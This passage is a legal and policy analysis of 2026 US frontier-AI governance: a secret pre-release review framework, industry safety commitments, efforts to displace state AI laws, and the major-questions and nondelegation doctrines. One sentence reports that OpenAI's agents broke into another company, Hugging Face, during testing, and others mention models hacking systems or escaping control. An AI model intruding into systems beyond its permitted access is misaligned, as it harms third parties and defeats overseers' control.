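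The White House has not explained the secrecy, beyond an official's remark that being unclassified does not mean that "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Some secrecy is sensible, because developers would learn from a public benchmark what to train for, and attackers would learn what the government considers dangerous. That is a reason to hide the tests and the threshold, which the order classifies anyway, but not much of a reason to hide who reviews a model, how a developer asks for a review, or what happens if the two sides disagree. Smaller laboratories complain that customers may prefer models that are "government-approved" under rules that only their larger competitors have seen. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups has called for publication.

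Keeping the framework secret would also make it harder to enforce. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish their general policies in the Federal Register, and protects people from being "adversely affected" by an unpublished policy unless they had actual notice of it. The government might argue that a voluntary framework is not such a policy. But if officials penalised a small laboratory for ignoring terms it had never seen, they would have to explain how it could have complied. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a weaker complaint because they attended the briefings.

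### Is this licensing in practice?

In the earlier article for the Center for American Progress, Conner argues that these steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. In Conner's view, the administration now decides what standard a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, and developers comply because they saw what happened to Anthropic in June. Conner does not oppose government control as such, and accepts that the action against Anthropic's Mythos model may have been legitimate. But Conner objects that a president can exercise this power in secret and without a statute. A president could, for example, make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats.

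Critics on the right have used the same words. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and predicted it would be more burdensome than Biden's policy.

The main evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave a small group of partners a preview, and said publicly that it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days later than planned.

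This shows that OpenAI did something it did not want to do and waited for officials before going further, but it is less clear how much control the officials had. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that officials had to approve each user of the preview. OpenAI's announcement said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. "Green light" is a reporter's phrase, and could mean either formal approval or an official saying that the tests had found nothing alarming. The framework did not exist yet, so the episode is evidence of how this administration treats developers rather than of how the framework operates.

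The first reply from the administration's side is that the companies consented. OpenAI agreed to the request, Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, and the companies at the August meeting accepted the framework. Joseph Hoefer, a consultant at the advocacy firm Monument Advocacy, described it to Axios as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". Some developers also have their own reasons to want testing. Anthropic has called for mandatory testing and for a government power to block dangerous models, so its agreement to voluntary testing shouldn't be taken as proof of duress. Any developer might also prefer that the NSA find a serious flaw before a criminal does.

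The reply also relies on the order's disclaimer, which is weaker support. The disclaimer shows that the order gives officials no power to refuse a release, but their leverage comes from export controls, contracts, and the many other government decisions that a large company needs, rather than from the order. A source told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House regards its model as a security risk.

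Conner's description is about right for how the few companies that make the most capable closed models behave, but it is wrong about the law. A developer that released a covered model without telling anyone would break no rule. To stop it, officials would need a separate power, such as the one they used against Anthropic, and would have difficulty defending that use on its own terms. But the developer also gets none of the protections of a real licensing system, such as published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. If officials delay approval indefinitely, the developer has no refusal to challenge in court. A court could step in if officials crossed the constitutional line between persuasion and coercion, but it would need evidence of a threat, and OpenAI has not alleged one.

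A clearer test would come if a developer declined a review and released its model anyway. Conner's argument would be much weaker if the developer faced no consequences. But few people would still call the framework voluntary if Commerce sent the developer a letter the following week.

### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further set of promises with Trump. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the title as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and the text is also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models hacking into other systems, accept outside assessments, and have an independent committee of the board review progress. *White House, major AI developers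 reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump himself called the commitments "morally binding".

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation. Anyone can read the accord, so it avoids the main fault of the August framework. But it covers companies' internal practices and does not replace the government's pre-release review.

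Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to work out how the government should handle AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Scott Kupor, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who signed the memorandum against Anthropic. The group adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of models. According to the White House, its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

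The task force has nevertheless told developers that delayed notification of incidents and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for them to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The August framework contained no process for public incident reports, even though OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during testing. The system Stan describes would inform officials, but the public might learn nothing from it.

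The task force needs no statute to ask for voluntary reports, but it would need a legal basis to punish late ones, and it has not named one. The most likely is the power to collect information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), since reports of models escaping control have at least as much to do with defence as the test results that Biden demanded. If Congress lets that power expire, Michael could still make incident reports a condition of Pentagon contracts. This would cover most of the leading developers, but only in their role as suppliers.

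### Who could enforce the promises

Like most executive orders, this one ends with a clause stating that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. If officials kept a developer's model for 45 days, the developer could not sue to enforce the order's 30-day limit. A hospital left off the list of trusted partners could not sue to be added.

A signed agreement can be a contract if both sides meant it to bind them. Commerce described the 2024 testing agreements as memoranda of understanding, a form that agencies often use for arrangements they do not expect to enforce. A cooperative research agreement is more likely to count as a contract. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2011), the Court of Federal Claims held the Air Force liable for breaching such an agreement by disclosing a company's proprietary information. A developer whose test results leaked could bring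 a similar claim, and the official who leaked them could face prosecution under the Trade Secrets Act. A contract would help the government much less, because a court would be very unlikely to order a developer that stopped sharing its models to resume, and the government would struggle to prove any financial loss.

Companies' public promises can also bind them through Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not have can break that law even if nothing required it to offer one. The FTC has used the section against companies that falsely claimed to follow the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield programmes, voluntary schemes for handling Europeans' personal data. The September accord is a similar public promise. The FTC would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable customers about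 something that mattered to them. A company that announced a yearly outside audit and never commissioned one would be an easy case. A promise of "robust internal controls" is probably too vague, and the 2023 commitments have the further weakness of stating only what the companies intended.

Enforcement also depends on the FTC choosing to sue, because private citizens cannot enforce section 5. For a first offence, the commission can usually obtain an order to stop but not a fine. Its chairman now helps to lead a task force that works with the same companies on the same accord, which could make him quicker to notice a broken promise or more reluctant to take it to court. Duball notes that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

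State officials do not have to wait for it. Most states have their own laws against deceptive practices, which attorneys general and, in many cases, customers can enforce. California also has a law, in force since January 2026, that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and prohibits materially false statements about whether they follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives California's attorney general a more direct way to hold a developer to its safety promises than any federal official has.

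## Displacing state AI laws by executive order

California's law against false safety statements is one of a growing number of state AI laws that the Trump administration wants to replace with a single, lighter federal standard. Congress has not passed one. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing several agencies to work against state laws through lawsuits, grant conditions and federal standards. A year later, the three state statutes aimed at frontier developers were all still law.

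### What can override a state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Congress can override, or pre-empt, state law through an explicit provision in a statute. Even without an explicit provision, a federal statute pre-empts a state law if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. A federal regulation can also pre-empt state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it. A court can declare that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution and forbid officials to enforce it.

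An executive order is not on that list. In *Medellín v. Texas*, for example, Texas courts were free to ignore a presidential memorandum. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), an analysis for the research group LawAI, points out that the December 2025 order does not claim to override any state law.

The best precedent for a president who wants to go further is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). The Court voted 5–4 to strike down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's agreements with European governments. Government lawyers could argue that AI is also a foreign policy matter, since the order describes a race with adversaries. But a domestic policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation lacks the support present in *Garamendi*, where the president had made agreements with foreign states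 and presidents had long settled such claims.

The administration could also argue that leaving AI unregulated is a federal policy that states must respect. The Court rejected a similar argument in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), holding that the Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards on boats did not stop an injured person's family from suing under state law. The June 2026 order has the same problem, because its testing framework is voluntary and leaves very little for state laws to conflict with.

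### What the three frontier laws require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's reporting rule. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who report serious dangers.

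New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a framework, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is broadly similar, but from 2028 it will also require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. No other state had required this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

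None of the three requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Bullock describes SB 53 as a light-touch law that requires the kind of safety protocol every frontier developer already publishes. A leaked draft of Trump's order criticised SB 53 by name, but the final version names only a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". Bullock took this to mean that a federal attack on SB 53 was now probable rather than virtually certain.

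### Lawsuits by the Justice Department

The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department did so in a memo of 9 January 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026). The order names no statute as authority for the task force, and the department hardly needs one beyond its general power to conduct the government's litigation (28 U.S.C. 516). In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the department persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down three of the four disputed parts of a state immigration law.

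The federal government would have difficulty finding grounds to sue. Arizona's law conflicted with a dense body of federal immigration statutes, and frontier AI has no comparable body of federal law. The president's dislike of a state law does not make it unlawful. Bullock adds that companies could already have sued if existing federal regulations overrode the main state laws, and knew of no such suit in December 2025. The absence of suits is fair but not conclusive evidence that federal regulations don't override these laws, because some developers did not want to sue. Anthropic, for example, had endorsed SB 53.

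In August 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's suit against a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). Such a statement gives the court the government's view without making the government a party. The department does not appear to have sued California, New York or Illinois over their frontier AI laws.

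### The Commerce Department's list

The order also required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March 2026. It cites 47 U.S.C. 902(b), which sets out the functions of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, two House Republicans counted 145 AI-related laws that states enacted in 2025, almost 50% more than in the previous year, and called the ones they singled out conflicting and burdensome. Only a few of the 145 laws concern how companies build or test their most capable models, so the total is a poor measure of how much state law affects frontier developers.

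The list is easy to defend because it has little legal effect. The government may publish its opinion of a state law, but the law firm Baker Botts notes that state laws already in effect remain fully enforceable unless a court intervenes. A state would have something to challenge only if an agency used the list to take away its funding. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce missed the March deadline, and the department does not appear to have published the list since.

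### Conditions on broadband money

Bullock expected the order's funding provisions to influence states more than anything else in it. In 2021 Congress set aside $42.45 billion for the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, which helps states extend high-speed internet. About $21 billion of that is left over after the states' building plans, partly because the Trump administration favoured cheaper technology. The order directed NTIA to deny this leftover money to states with "onerous" AI laws, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

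The order relies on 47 U.S.C. 1702(e)–(f). The government's best argument is that subsection (f) lets the head of NTIA approve additional uses of the money that are necessary for the programme's goals, and that a power to approve includes a power to set conditions. But authority over how a state spends a broadband grant does not extend to the state's other laws. The order tries to connect the two by asserting that fragmented AI laws threaten broadband projects. It is hard to see how they would, since making OpenAI publish a safety framework, for example, does not stop anyone from laying cable in rural California.

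The condition also has a constitutional problem. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. That condition was clear, it related to road safety, and the sum was small enough to leave states a real choice. Here the president rather than Congress would add the condition, years after Congress created the programme, and a state could lose its entire share of the leftover money.

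States have already won a similar case. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down the Transportation Department's attempt to make grant recipients help with immigration enforcement. According to Bullock, the court found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, violated the APA by acting arbitrarily, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

The broadband statute would make a repeat harder. It exempts NTIA's decisions from the APA, and in suits brought under the statute it requires courts to uphold those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that this restriction doesn't cover claims that NTIA had no power to act at all or violated the Constitution. Courts occasionally accept such arguments. The states have the better case on the merits, but there is a real risk that no court will decide it.

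So far they have had no exclusion to challenge. NTIA postponed its guidance in March. Its head, Arielle Roth, then promised Congress the guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In September NTIA opened a new round of construction grants but left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance", according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Senators from both parties were still pressing for the guidance on 30 September, according to Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026).

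The uncertainty may still influence some states. A small rural state that needs the money has a reason to delay an AI bill until it knows the rules. California and New York can more easily do without the money, so the threat is weakest against two of the states whose laws matter most to frontier developers.

The order also directed every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. A state might have to promise not to enforce an AI law while it receives the money. Bullock puts federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary. Some of the statutes behind these grants give agencies broad discretion, so a few conditions might hold up, particularly on grants related to AI.

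### A federal disclosure standard

The order directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. This tool threatens SB 53 and the RAISE Act most directly, but it has the weakest legal basis. The order cites no statute, and the FCC's main one, the Communications Act, covers telecommunications services, which AI models are not. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a supporter of pre-emption who studied the question and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

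The FCC has lost on this point before. After repealing its own net-neutrality rules, it tried to bar states from adopting theirs. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the D.C. Circuit held that the commission could not impose that general ban because it had no authority to regulate in that area.

Its most promising argument is much narrower. Section 253 of the Communications Act lets the FCC override state rules that effectively prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service. The FCC might have a case if a state's AI law kept a telephone company from running its network, but requiring Anthropic to report safety incidents doesn't do that.

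The FCC's 90 days start only when Commerce identifies the onerous laws, so until then the FCC has no deadline.

### The FTC and "truthful outputs"

The FTC was also late, but on 1 July 2026 it proposed the policy statement that the order had demanded. The commissioners approved it 2–0, according to PPC Land (2026). Relying on section 5 of the FTC Act, the FTC reasons that customers expect an AI system to answer accurately, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal deceives them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's AI Act appears to coerce companies into doing this and is therefore "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal law.

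The federal ban on deception would override a state law that ordered companies to lie to their customers. But Colorado's original law required only "reasonable care" to avoid unlawful discrimination, and Bullock found nothing in it that dictated an untruthful answer. A company could also obey both laws by telling its users how it had adjusted the model, since it would then be deceiving nobody. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law, as Tech Policy Press notes, so the FTC would have to show that the new version creates the same conflict.

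Even a final statement would be guidance, not a rule, as the law firm Steptoe points out. Judges would probably give little weight to the FTC's views on pre-emption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Food and Drug Administration's assertion that its labelling rules overrode state lawsuits, partly because the agency had not let the public comment on it. The FTC did ask for comments, until 31 July. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argued in its comment that the FTC was violating the First Amendment by making itself an arbiter of which AI outputs are accurate enough.

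The statement would hardly affect the three frontier laws in any case, because they do not tell a model what to answer.

### Do state laws burden interstate commerce?

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long held that this clause limits the states even when Congress has passed no relevant law, a principle known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Trump's order lists this principle first among the grounds for challenging state AI laws. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published a version of the argument three months earlier.

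The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. Since California raises few pigs, nearly all the cost of changing the pens fell on farmers elsewhere. The producers accepted that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected this as a general rule. The ruling answers most of the order's complaint about states that regulate beyond their borders, though a state still could not directly govern a model that a company builds, sells and runs entirely elsewhere.

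The producers' other argument came from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under *Pike*, even a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The producers lost this argument five to four. Bullock reads *Ross* as generally confining the doctrine to laws that discriminate against outsiders. That slightly overstates the ruling, because six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test and five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden.

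A challenger to the AI laws could build on those votes by arguing that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state in effect sets the rule for everyone, and that fifty states could each add their own forms and deadlines. This is a serious argument for a federal statute, but probably not enough to win under *Pike*. Publishing a safety framework costs very little for a company with $500 million in revenue, especially if it already publishes one. SB 53 also falls heavily on California companies, so it is hard to portray as a way of shifting costs to outsiders.

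A court would weigh the burden on interstate commerce against the safety benefit the states claim. Andreessen Horowitz replied that such laws are unlikely to make anyone much safer. It may be right, but to agree, a judge would have to overrule a legislature's estimate of an uncertain and possibly catastrophic risk. The Court in *Pike* also carefully distinguished the fruit-packing rule before it from safety regulation.

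State laws can differ without conflicting. Suppose a developer discovers an incident on 1 March 2027 that both New York's and California's laws cover. New York requires a report by 4 March and California by 16 March, so the developer can send both reports on the 4th. The Illinois audit requirement is more vulnerable to challenge because it costs more. The claim of an excessive burden would become much stronger if several states required separate audits under incompatible standards.

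Developers can also argue that a duty to publish is compelled speech. xAI has challenged another California law that requires AI companies to disclose what they used to train their models. A district court refused to block the law, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision. The outcome could affect all three frontier laws, although a state has a stronger reason to demand disclosure of safety risks than of training data.

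### Suits under ordinary consumer law

State attorneys general have also begun to use ordinary state laws on deceptive practices against developers. On 14 October 2026 eight of them filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. A month later California also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

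Laws against deception apply to every business and long predate AI, so they are a poor target for a campaign against AI regulation. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft bill that would suspend state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Even that bill would arguably not suspend laws against deception.

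## Testing a measure against the major-questions and nondelegation doctrines

A president who regulates AI under an old statute can usually find wording in it that arguably permits the action. But if the claimed power has vast economic and political significance, the major-questions doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide its use.

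Challengers would raise both doctrines against almost any ambitious measure on frontier models. Since the Supreme Court's tariff ruling in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the major-questions doctrine has been a serious threat to domestic measures and a smaller threat to measures that concern foreigners. Courts rarely decide cases on nondelegation grounds, but the doctrine affects how judges read vague statutes.

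### How the Court built the major-questions test

The Court was suspicious of new uses for old statutes well before it named the major-questions doctrine. In 2000 it held that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, although nicotine fits the statutory definition of a drug. During the pandemic it blocked a national halt to evictions, and then a workplace-safety rule that would have required 84 million workers to get vaccinated or take weekly tests.

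A Supreme Court majority first used the name "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency had normally based these limits on how much cleaner a plant could run. In 2015 it set limits that coal plants could not meet by running more cleanly, so their owners would have had to burn less coal and switch to gas, wind or solar power.

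The Court ruled against the agency, six to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that switching fuels might fit the definition of a "system", but thought a power to transform the electricity industry needed more than a plausible reading of the text. The agency had found this power in a little-used part of the Act, and Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar programme.

*Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) concerned a 2003 law that lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules of student-loan programmes in a national emergency. Biden's Secretary used the pandemic to justify cancelling about $430 billion of debt. Roberts, again writing for six justices, held that "modify" means making modest changes, and added that the major-questions doctrine led to the same result. The government had argued that emergency statutes exist to let officials deal with things Congress could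 not foresee, but the Court did not accept that as a reason to relax the test. It also noted that Congress had considered more than 80 student-loan bills in a single two-year term, which suggested that the issue was a major one.

Some large measures do survive. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court allowed a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers under a statute that did not mention vaccines. The health department regularly set safety conditions for hospitals, so one more was not a surprising use of its power.

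In his dissent in *Learning Resources*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh organises these cases around four questions. Has the government found a new power in an old statute, one that people would not have expected when Congress passed it? Has the executive read the statute this way before? Does the measure fit the official's usual work? Is the wording obscure or in a minor provision? Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted the other way, largely accepts these questions but warns that they are not a complete checklist.

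### The tariff case

In early 2025 Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs. The rate was 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most from China, and he later added at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. He changed the rates often, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. Small businesses and 12 states sued. Importers paid more than $200 billion while the tariffs were in force, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*.

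The government conceded that a president has no constitutional power of his own to impose tariffs in peacetime. Its case therefore depended on IEEPA, which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. On 20 February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that those words do not authorise tariffs.

In an opinion by Roberts, six justices agreed that IEEPA's long list of powers never mentions tariffs or duties, and that the government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" includes a power to tax. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century.

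The government relied on *Algonquin*, the 1976 decision that upheld fees on imported oil. The six justices distinguished it partly because the statute in that case lets the president take whatever action he "deems necessary". That distinction could help defend AI measures under the Defense Production Act (DPA), which uses similar language.

Only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied the major-questions doctrine. Roberts pointed out that the government expected the tariffs to cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, more than nine times the value of the student loans in *Nebraska*. He rejected an exception for emergencies because presidents can declare them easily. He also rejected one for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the power to impose tariffs to Congress alone.

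Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary. She counted nine verbs in IEEPA's list of powers, such as "block" and "prohibit", and 11 kinds of transaction they can apply to:

9 × 11 = 99 possible actions

None of the other 98 raises revenue, so a tariff would be the "odd man out". Kagan added that whenever Congress lets a president set tariffs, it caps the rate, limits the duration or requires an investigation first. On Trump's reading, a president could avoid all these limits by declaring an emergency.

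Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. He thought IEEPA clearly authorised tariffs. Richard Nixon's lawyers had defended a 10% tariff under the same words in an earlier statute, a court had agreed with them in 1975, and Congress had reused the words in IEEPA two years later. Kavanaugh also found it strange that a president could stop all imports from China but not impose even a one-dollar tariff on them. In his view, Congress deliberately gives presidents extra flexibility in emergencies, and IEEPA has limits, such as the need for an unusual foreign threat.

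He also argued that the major-questions doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Congress often deliberately gives presidents broad discretion there, so a judge who demands specific words may defeat what Congress wanted. The Court had never before applied the doctrine to a foreign-affairs statute.

| Justices | Does IEEPA authorise tariffs? | View of the major-questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
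| Roberts | No | Applies, even though tariffs affect foreign affairs |
| Gorsuch | No | Applies, but with less force where the president has independent constitutional power |
| Barrett | No | Applies, as part of reading a statute in context |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Unnecessary, because ordinary reading gives the answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Satisfied here, and should not apply to foreign affairs |

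These divisions may matter more for AI measures than the result does. Only three justices applied the major-questions doctrine to a statute about foreign affairs, and their part of the opinion does not bind lower courts. But Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito have all supported the doctrine in domestic cases. A challenger relying on it can therefore hope for six votes against a rule about what American companies sell to Americans, but perhaps only three against an export control.

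### Did the doctrine come out stronger or weaker?

Ronald Levin, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review that the case weakened the major-questions doctrine. Nothing in Roberts's opinion suggests that he would have decided the case differently without the doctrine. Barrett now describes it as an ordinary way of reading statutes, which Levin thinks makes her support "nominal at best".

Gorsuch drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Kagan had relied on the novelty of the tariffs, the breadth of the claimed power and the way Congress usually delegates. Gorsuch pointed out that these are the considerations behind the major-questions doctrine, and wrote that Kagan's group had "all but" applied it. Kagan replied that she was not a convert. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counts four opinions that embrace the doctrine, but in different ways.

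Gorsuch and Barrett understand the major-questions doctrine differently, and the difference could decide a close case. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's constitutional role, so if Congress was not clear enough, the government can lose even when it has the more natural reading of a statute. Barrett uses the size and novelty of a claimed power to find the statute's most natural reading, and would then follow that reading. If a statute's best reading lets the president demand AI safety reports but Congress never addressed the point directly, Gorsuch might strike the demand down and Barrett might uphold it.

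Levin is probably right that the doctrine is now less likely to change the result of a case by itself. But the ruling also made the doctrine easier to use against presidents. In 2023, in a case about Biden's vaccine order for federal contractors, a Ninth Circuit panel held that the doctrine restrains agencies but not the president. The court later vacated that decision because Biden had withdrawn the order. In *Learning Resources*, three justices applied the doctrine directly to a president, and Kavanaugh objected because the case concerned foreign affairs, not because a president had acted.

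Challengers should argue first that a measure's novelty is evidence of what the statute means, and only then that it is a reason to require clearer wording. The first argument can appeal to Kagan's group as well as to justices who favour the major-questions doctrine.

### Why nondelegation rarely defeats a statute

Under the "intelligible principle" test, which comes from a 1928 case about tariffs, Congress may let the executive make rules if it gives enough guidance about what they should achieve. The Court has struck down statutes for lack of guidance only in 1935. Since then it has accepted guidance as loose as an instruction to regulate "in the public interest", partly because judges have no obvious way to decide how much guidance is enough.

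In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court declined to adopt a stricter nondelegation test, though the case seemed well suited to one. A 2006 law made sex offenders register and let the attorney general decide how it applied to the roughly half a million people convicted before it passed. Herman Gundy, one of those people, argued that Congress had let a prosecutor write criminal law. Kagan, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, read the law as requiring the attorney general to register all the earlier offenders as soon as feasible. On that reading, Congress had made the main decision and left only the practical details. Alito cast the fifth vote to uphold the law but said he would be willing to reconsider the test. Gorsuch, Roberts and Thomas dissented.

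That left several justices apparently ready for a change, but the Court did not make one in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" contributions from telephone companies to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, among others. The challengers wanted Congress to set a rate or a maximum amount. The Court upheld the scheme six to three, with Roberts in the majority. Kagan reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, since the commission may not collect more than the programme needs. But she wrote that Congress must give more guidance when the power would affect the entire national economy.

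Courts are even more lenient about foreign affairs. In *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Court upheld a law that let the president decide whether to ban arms sales to two countries at war. Gorsuch reads that decision narrowly, because Congress had specified the goods, the countries and the purpose. Thomas would go much further than the Court has. In a *Learning Resources* opinion that no other justice joined, he argued that the nondelegation doctrine protects only against rules that take away life, liberty or property, and that foreign trade is a privilege. On that view, Congress could give the president almost unlimited control over exports of AI, but not over its sale at home.

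A court is therefore very unlikely to strike down the DPA or the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) for lack of an intelligible principle. The doctrine's more realistic effect, as *Gundy* shows, is to give judges a reason to choose a narrower reading when a broad one would leave an official with almost no guidance. For example, if "national defense" covered anything that makes the country stronger, the DPA would let a president control nearly any industry, so judges would look for a narrower reading.

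### A duty to report test results under the DPA

Suppose that the Commerce Department revived Biden's requirement that frontier developers report their safety tests. In economic terms this is a small measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected at most 15 companies to report. If each spent $10 million a year on its reports, which is probably far too much:

15 × $10 million = $150 million a year

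The debt cancellation in *Nebraska* was almost 3,000 times larger. A challenger would have to rely on political significance instead, and could cite *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), where the Court refused to let the attorney general use a federal drug law to stop doctors from helping terminally ill patients die, an issue of great moral but little economic importance. Kavanaugh counts it among the major-questions cases. But the attorney general was trying to forbid something Oregon allowed, whereas a developer that reports its test results can still release its model.

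The reporting duty is partly novel, since BIS has long used the DPA to survey industries but had not used it to require a standing report on the safety of a product. The duty also only partly fits the statute, because the DPA concerns defence supply rather than public safety.

Proposals for mandatory testing and reporting that never reached a vote are weak evidence here. H.R. 7688 would not change the central wording of the information power, which might suggest that Congress is content with the power, or that nobody was thinking about AI reports.

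The challengers' best argument is that the claimed power has no clear limit. If Commerce may demand safety results from AI developers because AI is useful for defence, it could demand them from makers of cars, medicines and batteries for the same reason. A president could then start building a regulatory system for any of those industries without asking Congress.

The government would answer that it is only asking for information, and that the DPA leaves the choice of reports to the president. It could also quote Kavanaugh, who wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the major-questions doctrine does not reflect what Congress normally intends in national-security statutes. The DPA is a national-security statute, even though these reports would come from American companies about their work in the United States.

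The government has the better case. There is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that a court would strike down a reporting duty under the major-questions doctrine. A court is more likely to strike down part of it on an ordinary reading of the Defense Production Act.

### A licence for foreign access to one model

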